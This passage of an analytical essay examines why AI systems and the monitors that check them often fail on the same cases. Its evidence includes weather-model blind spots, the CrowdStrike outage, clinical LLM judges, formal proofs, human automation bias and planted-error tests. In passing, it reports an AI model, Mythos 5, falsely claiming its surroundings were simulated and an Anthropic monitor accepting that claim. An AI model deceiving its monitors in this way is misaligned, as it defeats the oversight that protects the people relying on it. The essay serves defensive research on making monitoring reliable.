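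Removing the same amount of data at random did no harm, so the missing storms caused the failure, not the smaller archive. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the model kept some of its ability to forecast them there, presumably because it had learned from similar storms in the other ocean. This kind of failure therefore becomes severe only when an event is unlike anything in the record, not just new to one region.

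Real records contain gaps even when no one deliberately deletes data. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examined temperatures and winds in 2020 that broke the local record for the month. Three AI models mostly beat HRES, Europe's leading physics-based model, on average weather, but HRES was more accurate on the records at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew steadily as events broke the record by wider margins, as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in the archive.

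### Did the models miss the same records?

Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models' forecasts of records were correlated with one another, and concluded that the models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. The conclusion is plausible, but this correlation can't establish it, because two perfect forecasters would also agree completely without making any errors.

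Miss rates for the individual models at least put limits on how often they fail together. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives these rates for three AI models and HRES, for 2022 forecasts one to ten days ahead. If the AI models catch 4%, 9% and 10% of wind records, they can't catch more than 23% between them, so all three must miss at least 77%. The bottom three rows of the table come from applying that reasoning, and the assumption of independence, to each type of record.

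| | Heat records | Cold records | Wind records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by HRES (physics) | 47% | 49% | 62% |
| Missed by Pangu-Weather | 82% | 94% | 96% |
| Missed by GraphCast | 70% | 70% | 91% |
| Missed by Aurora | 73% | 65% | 90% |
| Missed by all three AI models, lowest possible | 25% | 29% | 77% |
| The same if misses were independent | 42% | 43% | 79% |
| The same, highest possible | 70% | 65% | 90% |

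Each of these AI models missed nearly all wind records, so they must have failed together on most of them. For heat and cold records, the joint miss rate could be well below or well above the rate expected if the models failed independently, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

HRES raised far more false alarms, although it looks better at warning of heat records. It forecast about one and a half times as many records as occurred, and 65% of those forecasts were wrong, compared with 29% of Aurora's. Counting only the records that occurred favours models that predict records more often. After correcting for this tendency, Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts were about equally informative about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) went further and rated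 AI forecasts as more informative in most settings.

### A shared habit of caution

AI models that have the information to predict records can still miss them because developers trained the models to give a single forecast with the smallest average error, which lies in the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that tomorrow will reach 40°C and a 70% chance that it will reach 34°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 35.8°C. If the local record is 38°C, even a model with exactly the right odds will not forecast a new record.

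Every model trained this way will tend to make the same mistake, whatever company built it. Developers can remove this common cause of missed warnings by training models to produce a range of outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI models of this newer type with the main European physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 runs with slightly different conditions, on heat records over land in 2022.

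An ensemble is like a panel of monitors, which all fail together when the temperature exceeds every run's prediction. This happened for 39–45% of records with the physics-based ensemble, but only 9–21% with the AI models. A standard statistical correction cut the physics-based figure to 9–16%, so most of those joint failures came from a bias that all 50 runs shared and that forecasters could measure and remove.

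The AI models' lead was smaller against weather station readings, where 50–52% of records were higher than every AI run, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The lead also varied between two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022, which contained about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records but shared only 317,000. The AI models did clearly better than the physics-based ensemble on the reconstruction that developers had used to fine-tune them, but had no consistent lead on the other. A monitor may therefore look most reliable when its owner tests it against the data used to tune it.

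Errors in a shared record can also persist in newer models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's FGN model located about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did. But FGN and another Google model, GenCast, underestimated the strongest winds by similar amounts at short and medium range. ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds, and the models' forecasts of storm strength stayed close to ERA5 even after further training on more detailed data.

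### From storms to social change

In weather forecasting, AI systems trained on the same record can share a blind spot that average scores hide. Better training can shrink that blind spot within a few years, which is evidence against it being a fixed property of AI. It is much less certain how far either finding applies to the social effects of AI.

Society is harder to forecast than the weather in several respects. The laws of physics are the same in a record heatwave as on an ordinary day, so a weather model may be able to predict an unfamiliar result by combining familiar processes. But if AI systems took over much of a profession's work, people might change the rules, institutions and habits that produced the old data. Earlier technologies could serve as the "other ocean" from which a forecaster learns, but nobody can repeat the comparison often enough to find out how similar they are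 to AI. Social forecasters also have no equivalent of the equations of fluid motion, which give meteorologists a second method that does not depend on learning patterns from the past.

Even that second method is not fully separate. Physics-based models helped create the archive that AI models learn from, and most AI forecasts still start from a physics-based system's estimate of current conditions. If that estimate misses a developing storm, both kinds of model may miss it.

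### One update to every system

A single update can also suddenly make independent systems fail together. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new file of detection rules to Windows computers that ran its software, and the file crashed them. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, but by then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft figure reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024). Mac and Linux computers were unharmed.

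The fault occurred because a new rule required the software to examine a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program that checked new rules was also written on the assumption that there would be 21, so it approved the file. Earlier tests had accepted any value in the 21st position and never triggered the fault. As with Ariane 5, the check relied on the same wrong assumption as the rule it was checking.

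CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the trouble-free use of four earlier sets of rules of this type among the reasons for releasing the new ones. The company released its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent rule files to everyone at once, because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats. The pressure to update every system immediately is greatest when a new threat has just appeared, which suggests one way that systems could fail together at a dangerous time.

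The CrowdStrike failure was an ordinary software bug, and the company says the rules were separate from its AI. A similar failure among AI monitors is still hypothetical, but past records would give little warning of it. Suppose ten monitors from different vendors all run on one base model. On 364 days of the year, each independently misses 5% of serious errors. On the remaining day, a bad update to the base model makes all ten miss everything. That day raises each monitor's average miss rate for the year only from 5% to 5.3%, but it raises the chance that a serious error gets past all ten from about one in 10 trillion to one in 365.

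CrowdStrike's faulty update visibly crashed computers, so the company learned of its mistake quickly. An update that made a monitor too lenient would reduce the number of alarms, which the monitor's owner might take as good news.

### Systems that react to one another

In financial markets, similar systems can cause an emergency that they fail to predict. Suppose ten funds hold the same shares, and a sale by any one of them would lower the price by 1%. A risk model that covers one fund at a time will correctly predict a 1% loss. But if all ten funds use similar models that trigger sales on the same news, and the effects add up, the price will fall by 10%. A supervisor whose own model also covers funds separately may have approved all ten.

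The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more similar across firms and so amplify market stress. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis. Both warnings describe what could happen, not a crisis that AI has already caused.

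Experimental evidence is less alarming so far. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave language models a laboratory test of herding in which traders can follow either their own information or the crowd. The models followed the crowd less than people had, but they could be led to herd when explicitly told to maximise profit.

This is some reassurance about AI traders copying each other, but similar systems can act alike without copying. The experiment gave each trader separate private information. If many real traders use the same base model to read the same news, they may independently reach the same conclusion and all sell on the same afternoon. Nobody appears to have measured whether supervisors' AI tools would miss the same build-up of risk as the traders' tools, so that concern rests entirely on analogy.

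### Large harms may be easier to see

We have good reason to expect the opposite of the fourth premise, because a serious harm usually leaves more evidence than a trivial one. If a monitor has a 50% chance of missing any one sign, and a large failure produces five independent signs, the monitor will miss all five only about 3% of the time. In Anthropic's search of its own records, Claude found all four known break-ins, although it may well have overlooked many smaller faults.

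Some evidence from weather forecasting suggests that AI keeps its advantage over physics-based forecasts as events become rarer. The better of the two AI models that Wessel and colleagues tested beat physics-based forecasts by 23% for moderately hot conditions and by 24% for records. Chalumeau and colleagues found that AI's advantage was larger near cyclones than across the globe.

In a reversal of the expected roles, the older physics-based models failed together on Hurricane Isaias, a dangerous storm that struck Florida in October 2026, and AI models supplied the independent check. According to Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, the two main physics-based ensembles, one European and one American, both placed landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Their track errors were more than double the five-year average. The AI models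 leaned further east and were more accurate. One storm is little evidence of which method is better, but it shows that one family of methods can share a blind spot that another lacks.

People also pay more attention in a crisis. eNCA reports that the National Hurricane Center's specialists compare the models, whose predictions can change sharply from one run to the next. They also use live aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's structure, and can notice that it is already stronger than the models predicted.

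But extra evidence and extra attention don't always help. The five signs of trouble are no better than one if the monitor misses them all for the same reason. The FourCastNet experiment showed this when the model treated a storm of unfamiliar strength as one that was about to fade. Attention tends to rise once harm is visible, which is early enough to withdraw a faulty file but may be too late for a slow loss of skills in a profession or a weakness that thousands of companies have already built into their software.

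### The missing measurements

Under the fourth premise, monitors' failures overlap most in novel, high-stakes cases, but hardly any studies have measured this directly. A direct test would compare the share of serious errors that several monitors all missed with the same share for ordinary errors, at similar false-alarm rates. If those rates could differ freely, a monitor could score perfectly by flagging everything.

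Researchers could do much of this now for weather. Many of the forecasts are in a public archive, so they could count how many records every AI model missed and how many of those a physics-based model caught. They would need to treat a heatwave as one event, since one heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points on the map.

AI monitoring has no such archive. Suppose two monitors each miss half of all serious errors. Half of the errors would get past both if the monitors miss the same ones, but only a quarter would if they miss errors independently. A study would need about 26 separate serious errors to have an 80% chance of telling the difference. Anthropic's test of its monitors on real break-ins covered three incidents. Two of the monitors did poorly on different incidents, which is mildly encouraging, but three is far too few to estimate how often monitors miss the same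 error.

Researchers could test whether monitors fail together without waiting for 26 disasters. They could adapt the method that Sun and colleagues used for storms by removing one kind of failure from the training data of several different monitors, then testing whether all of them miss it. The result would depend on how closely the removed failures resembled those that remained, and a new kind of danger might resemble neither.

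## What would make a check independent?

Suppose a company has to choose between two monitors. The strong one misses only 5% of ordinary errors, but 20% of the acting system's errors have causes that also affect this monitor, and it misses all of those. In total it misses 24% of errors (the 20%, plus 5% of the other 80%). The crude one has no causes of error in common with the acting system and misses 20% of errors, so it is the better choice, even though the strong one would miss only a quarter as many errors on a benchmark whose errors came from other sources.

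In general, let b be the shared-error fraction, m the strong monitor's miss rate on the other errors, and q the independent monitor's miss rate. The independent monitor catches more errors if

q < b + (1 − b)m.

If m is 5% and q is 20%, this is true whenever b is above about 16%. If b were 10%, the strong monitor would miss only 14.5% and would be the better choice. An owner who doesn't know b can't tell which monitor to buy, even if the benchmark scores are reliable.

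Independence matters even more for a second check. Two copies of the strong monitor would still miss at least the 20% of errors with a shared cause. The strong monitor and the crude one together would miss only 4.8% (24% × 20%), if their misses are unrelated. Even an independent monitor that missed 80% of errors would be slightly more useful than a second copy, since it and the strong monitor would together miss 19.2% (24% × 80%).

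Few monitors are completely independent of the systems they check. In practice, an owner can only remove some of the shared causes of failure and find out which ones remain.

### Different methods

A check that uses a different method may fail on different cases, even if it isn't very good overall. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this on the work of AI agents that look up health records and order drugs and laboratory tests. Ghafouri planted one error in each of 416 copies of correct examples. Six judge models looked for errors, and so did a program that applied fixed rules about matters such as patient identity and dosage.

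| Planted error | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory test skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Order reported but never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Value misreported | 70% | 35% |
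| All errors | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97% of the errors. Both missed the other 3%, slightly less than the 4% expected if their misses had been independent. Adding more judges helped much less. Ghafouri scored judges by the share of faulty copies they flagged minus the share of correct originals they flagged. The best judge scored 0.81 alone, and all six together scored about 0.85.

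The rules would probably do worse in a real hospital, because Ghafouri designed both the rules and the planted errors, and a rule can't catch a mistake its author didn't think of. The correct originals had already passed the rules, so the test can't measure how often the rules raise false alarms.

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that fixed tests can also check research claims. The researchers turned claims such as "method A beats method B on these four datasets" into tests that a computer could run on a paper's own numbers. The tests caught all 553 errors planted in the papers' tables, while two AI judges caught 342 and 319. But only 54 of 243 claims could be put into this form and linked to evidence. Eight of those 54 contradicted the evidence. Two were real errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed, but four came from mistakes in converting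 the papers into a machine-readable format.

It is harder to get independent answers from one model by changing only how it works. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, tried this with specifications, which are formal statements of what a program should do. One program had to find the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and return −1 if there is no such place. A model wrote 30 specifications for it. Eight made the same mistake, allowing −1 even when such a place existed, and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the wrong specification.

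Dai and colleagues cut a model's first attempts into fragments and used them to build two small formal languages. The same specification must have a different structure in each language, so the model can't just repeat itself. The model writes the specification in both languages, and the system accepts it only if a separate program proves that the two versions mean the same thing.

Writing the two specifications in different languages made matching errors less common but did not eliminate them. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, the share that were wrong in exactly the same way fell from 25.2% for single-language pairs to 21.9% on one set of programming tasks, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on a harder set. On the harder set, an average of 57% of the specifications that the system accepted passed every correctness test, compared with 43% of those chosen by voting.

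But the system accepted a specification for only 8.8% of the harder tasks, while voting accepted one for 48.8%. Much of this caution was justified, because the model's first attempts included a correct specification for only 13% of those tasks. The first attempts are also the main remaining common cause of failure, since both languages are built from them. Dai and colleagues found that when the system accepted a wrong specification, usually none of the first attempts had been right.

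Both versions also start from the same description of the task, which may be unclear. For example, one description did not specify how to treat an empty word. In one language, eight of the model's ten specifications followed one reading, and in the other language all ten followed the opposite one. The disagreement revealed the ambiguity but could not settle which reading was right, so somebody had to decide.

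### Different evidence

A monitor can also become more independent by looking at evidence that the acting system did not produce. When Ghafouri showed the judges only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct originals and were no better than chance at telling faulty work from correct work. Seeing the agent's actions helped, and seeing what the health records had returned helped even more, raising the average score by another 0.39.

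Seeing the agent's own reasoning did not improve the judges' overall score and made them worse at catching misreported values. Similarly, in one incident, Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's false claim that its surroundings were simulated. Good evidence isn't always enough, either. Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which judges had called work safe, and in nine of them the judge had noticed that a value contradicted the record but passed the work anyway.

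Records stay independent only while the acting system can't change them. In Ghafouri's test environment, the server did not save the agents' orders. In a working hospital, though, an agent's mistake could enter the records and become part of the evidence a monitor later uses.

If one AI system runs a factory and another reads its reports, both may accept the same wrong figure for emissions. Physical measurements avoid this problem. A sensor in the chimney, for example, measures the smoke directly. The sensor can still be faulty, so it helps to have a second instrument of a different type. Somebody also has to choose what to measure, and that choice can be a shared source of error.

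*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a well-known case in which a commercial algorithm selected patients for extra care by using their past medical costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients too low. Anyone who checked its predictions against spending records would have found them accurate. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

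### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker, such as the one in the widely used Lean language, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. It rejects a wrong step no matter which model wrote it or how convincing it looks to another model. Unless the checker has a bug, a proof that passes has no errors of reasoning, but it may still prove the wrong statement.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that, roughly, a continuous curve over a closed and bounded set has a highest point. One plausible Lean version omits the condition that the set can't be empty, which makes the statement false. Another puts "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order, so it means only that for every point there is some point at least as high. This is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a proof of this version, but the proof would give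 no evidence that the original theorem is true.

A search for counterexamples can catch the first mistake, because the empty set is a counterexample, but it can't catch the second, because a true statement has none. If a statement with either mistake enters a shared library, every proof that builds on it will have the same flaw.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's collection of formally stated mathematical problems, classifies the errors in these statements. Some come from quirks of Lean, such as 2 − 3 equalling 0 for natural numbers. Others are already in the source, where the published problem isn't what its author intended. Two AI models that translate the same flawed source will probably both reproduce the flaw.

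Software can also be proved correct against a specification that doesn't capture what its engineers need. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise their specifications extensively to match what they wanted the system to do. In an earlier study cited by Dai and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote conditions that a program's output had to meet. Among the sets of conditions that raised no false alarms on a correct program, only 39.5% rejected every faulty version. Even a correct proof that the horizontal velocity value could never overflow on Ariane 4's flight path would not have prevented Ariane 5 from breaking up.

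Proof is still useful because it reduces what people have to check. They can read the statement and test it on examples with known answers instead of reading a long argument. But this only works for questions that someone can state formally. Nobody knows how to express as a theorem that an AI tool won't weaken a profession's skills.

### People

People are a natural choice for an independent check, since AI models tend to differ from human judgment in the same ways. But people may stop being independent once they see the AI's answer.

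Sánchez's review describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Readers typically found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when working alone, but only 39% when they could see its prompts. The prompts therefore weakened the human check in the cases where it was most needed. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

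Training may not stop people from relying on an AI's wrong advice. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

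How easy it is to correct the AI also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

People don't always defer to AI, though. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice, which makes people less accurate but doesn't make them repeat the AI's errors. People also defer to human experts. According to Sánchez, one experiment found that wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when it supposedly came from a human expert.

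People may also lose the skills they need to check AI. A study in Poland compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI became part of their routine work. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the procedures before and 22.4% after. The study had no comparison group, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

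A larger Norwegian trial did not find this effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the trial can't rule out a modest decline. The AI had not raised these doctors' detection rate while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much.

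Short experiments show that AI can quickly reduce people's unaided performance, although this may be partly a loss of effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5, and then removed the AI without warning. People who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. The selection of participants may have exaggerated that gap. In a larger experiment that fixed this problem, the figures were 71% and 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, though participants had chosen how to use it.

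AI can still make human checks better overall. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced scan-reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. So any deference to the AI in this trial did not cancel out its benefits.

An organisation can get an independent human opinion by having people record their judgment before they see the AI's. This prevents the AI's suggestions from influencing them, but it loses much of the time the AI would have saved. People also need regular practice without AI, or they may not be able to judge a case alone.

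### Measuring independence

An owner can directly measure how often the acting system and the monitor miss the same errors by planting known ones. Suppose the owner plants 200 errors in material that the acting system uses, and the acting system overlooks 40 of them while the monitor overlooks 30. If their misses were independent, about six errors would get past both. If 24 do, the monitor misses 60% of the errors that the acting system overlooks, but only about 4% of the others. The owner couldn't detect this from the monitor's overall miss rate, which is 15% in both cases.

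Testers can plant errors in the instructions as well as in the work. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put mistakes in the physics guide that a coding agent had to follow, without telling the agent. The agent got credit only if it identified the mistake, named the relation it affected and proposed a correction. Giving the same guide to a monitor would show whether it accepts the same false premises as the agent.

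In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors and all of the systems together caught 93, which is good evidence that combining systems can help. But if their misses had been independent, the systems together would almost certainly have caught all 100. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all of their measures.

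The systems in Litvak's ranking produced about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were wrong. Litvak also built the test with help from Claude and used an AI judge to decide which comments matched the planted errors. An AI that helps choose the errors may leave out the kinds that AI systems tend to miss, so some of the errors should come from people or real accidents.

Repeating a test doesn't necessarily provide more evidence. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor examined 24 flawed medical models three times each and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs. All three misses were of the same flaw. Because the three verdicts on each model always agreed, the 72 runs provided only as much evidence as 24. The number of separate errors limits what a test can show. If a monitor catches all of 100 separate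 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be about 3%.

Comparing past warnings with later outcomes is a more realistic test. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers compared its warnings with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one alert at a time had no good way to notice these error rates.

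Such a comparison has to include cases that the monitor passed, because investigating only its alarms would reveal its false alarms but not what it missed. People should examine a random sample of the passed cases, much as the inspectors in Gujarat repeated a random sample of readings.

Gorbett and colleagues show that contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when the owner has no known answers to compare with. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error, whichever claim is true.

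This method gives only a minimum for the number of errors the models share. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs they also accept the true claim, which reveals the error. In the other four they reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look just like agreement on the truth. Without further assumptions, no analysis of these answers can distinguish such errors from correct agreement. Contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset, after correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The method works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones people would most like to use.

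Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find the remaining errors from the models' internal signals. They trained a detector to rank the claims that two models both accepted by how likely each was to be a shared error. On familiar kinds of data, it ranked a shared error above a true claim 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On new kinds of data, this fell to about 65%. Using both models' signals worked no better than using only those of the more informative model. Such a detector can help people decide what to review first, but it can't show that the remaining claims are safe, especially in unfamiliar situations.

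### Cost and speed

Fixed rules take a lot of work to write but run quickly. The AI judges that He and colleagues tested took nine to ten times as long per check as the fixed tests did. Using two formal languages required about 1.4 times as much text processing as voting. Prices also vary widely between tools. In Litvak's test, the best general model cost about $0.30 per paper, while Refine.ink, a specialised review service, cost about $50. Refine.ink caught fewer errors overall, but it caught more of the errors the best model had missed than any other system did. A buyer who compared only the average cost per error would probably have rejected Refine.ink, even though it was the most useful second check.

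Each added monitor also brings its own false alarms. If one action in 100 were faulty, only a quarter of the alarms from Ghafouri's strongest judge would be real.

| Check | Main cost | Usefulness when AI changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Experts' time to write them | High until the task itself changes |
| Two formal languages | More computing, and no answer for many tasks | High, because the owner can repeat the process with each new model |
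| Outside records and physical measurements | Access, instruments and inspectors | High for immediate effects, low for slow ones |
| Machine-checked proof | Writing and checking the statement | High for the few questions that people can state formally |
| People who judge before seeing the AI's answer | Skilled time | Limited to a sample of cases |
| Planted errors | Devising new errors | High if the errors stay secret and up to date |
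| Comparison with outcomes | Waiting for the outcomes | Low, unless outcomes arrive within days or weeks |

A measurement of independence can go out of date whenever either system changes. Comparing warnings with outcomes may take longer than the models stay in use, but an owner can repeat a planted-error test after every update. The owner also needs to replace the errors regularly. AI models caught so many of the errors in Litvak's first set that it was useless for comparing them, and Litvak notes that publishing a test destroys its value.

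People can estimate how many errors get past the monitors without reading everything that AI systems produce, by checking a random sample of the decisions that raised no alarm. If one in 1,000 of these decisions is wrong, people who carefully check 3,000 of them have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The sample needed is about the same size whether the acting system made a million decisions or a hundred million, so a team of fixed size can keep measuring the problem as AI output grows. The team can't correct the errors outside its sample, and if serious errors occur in only one in a million decisions, it would have to check about three million for the same chance of finding one.
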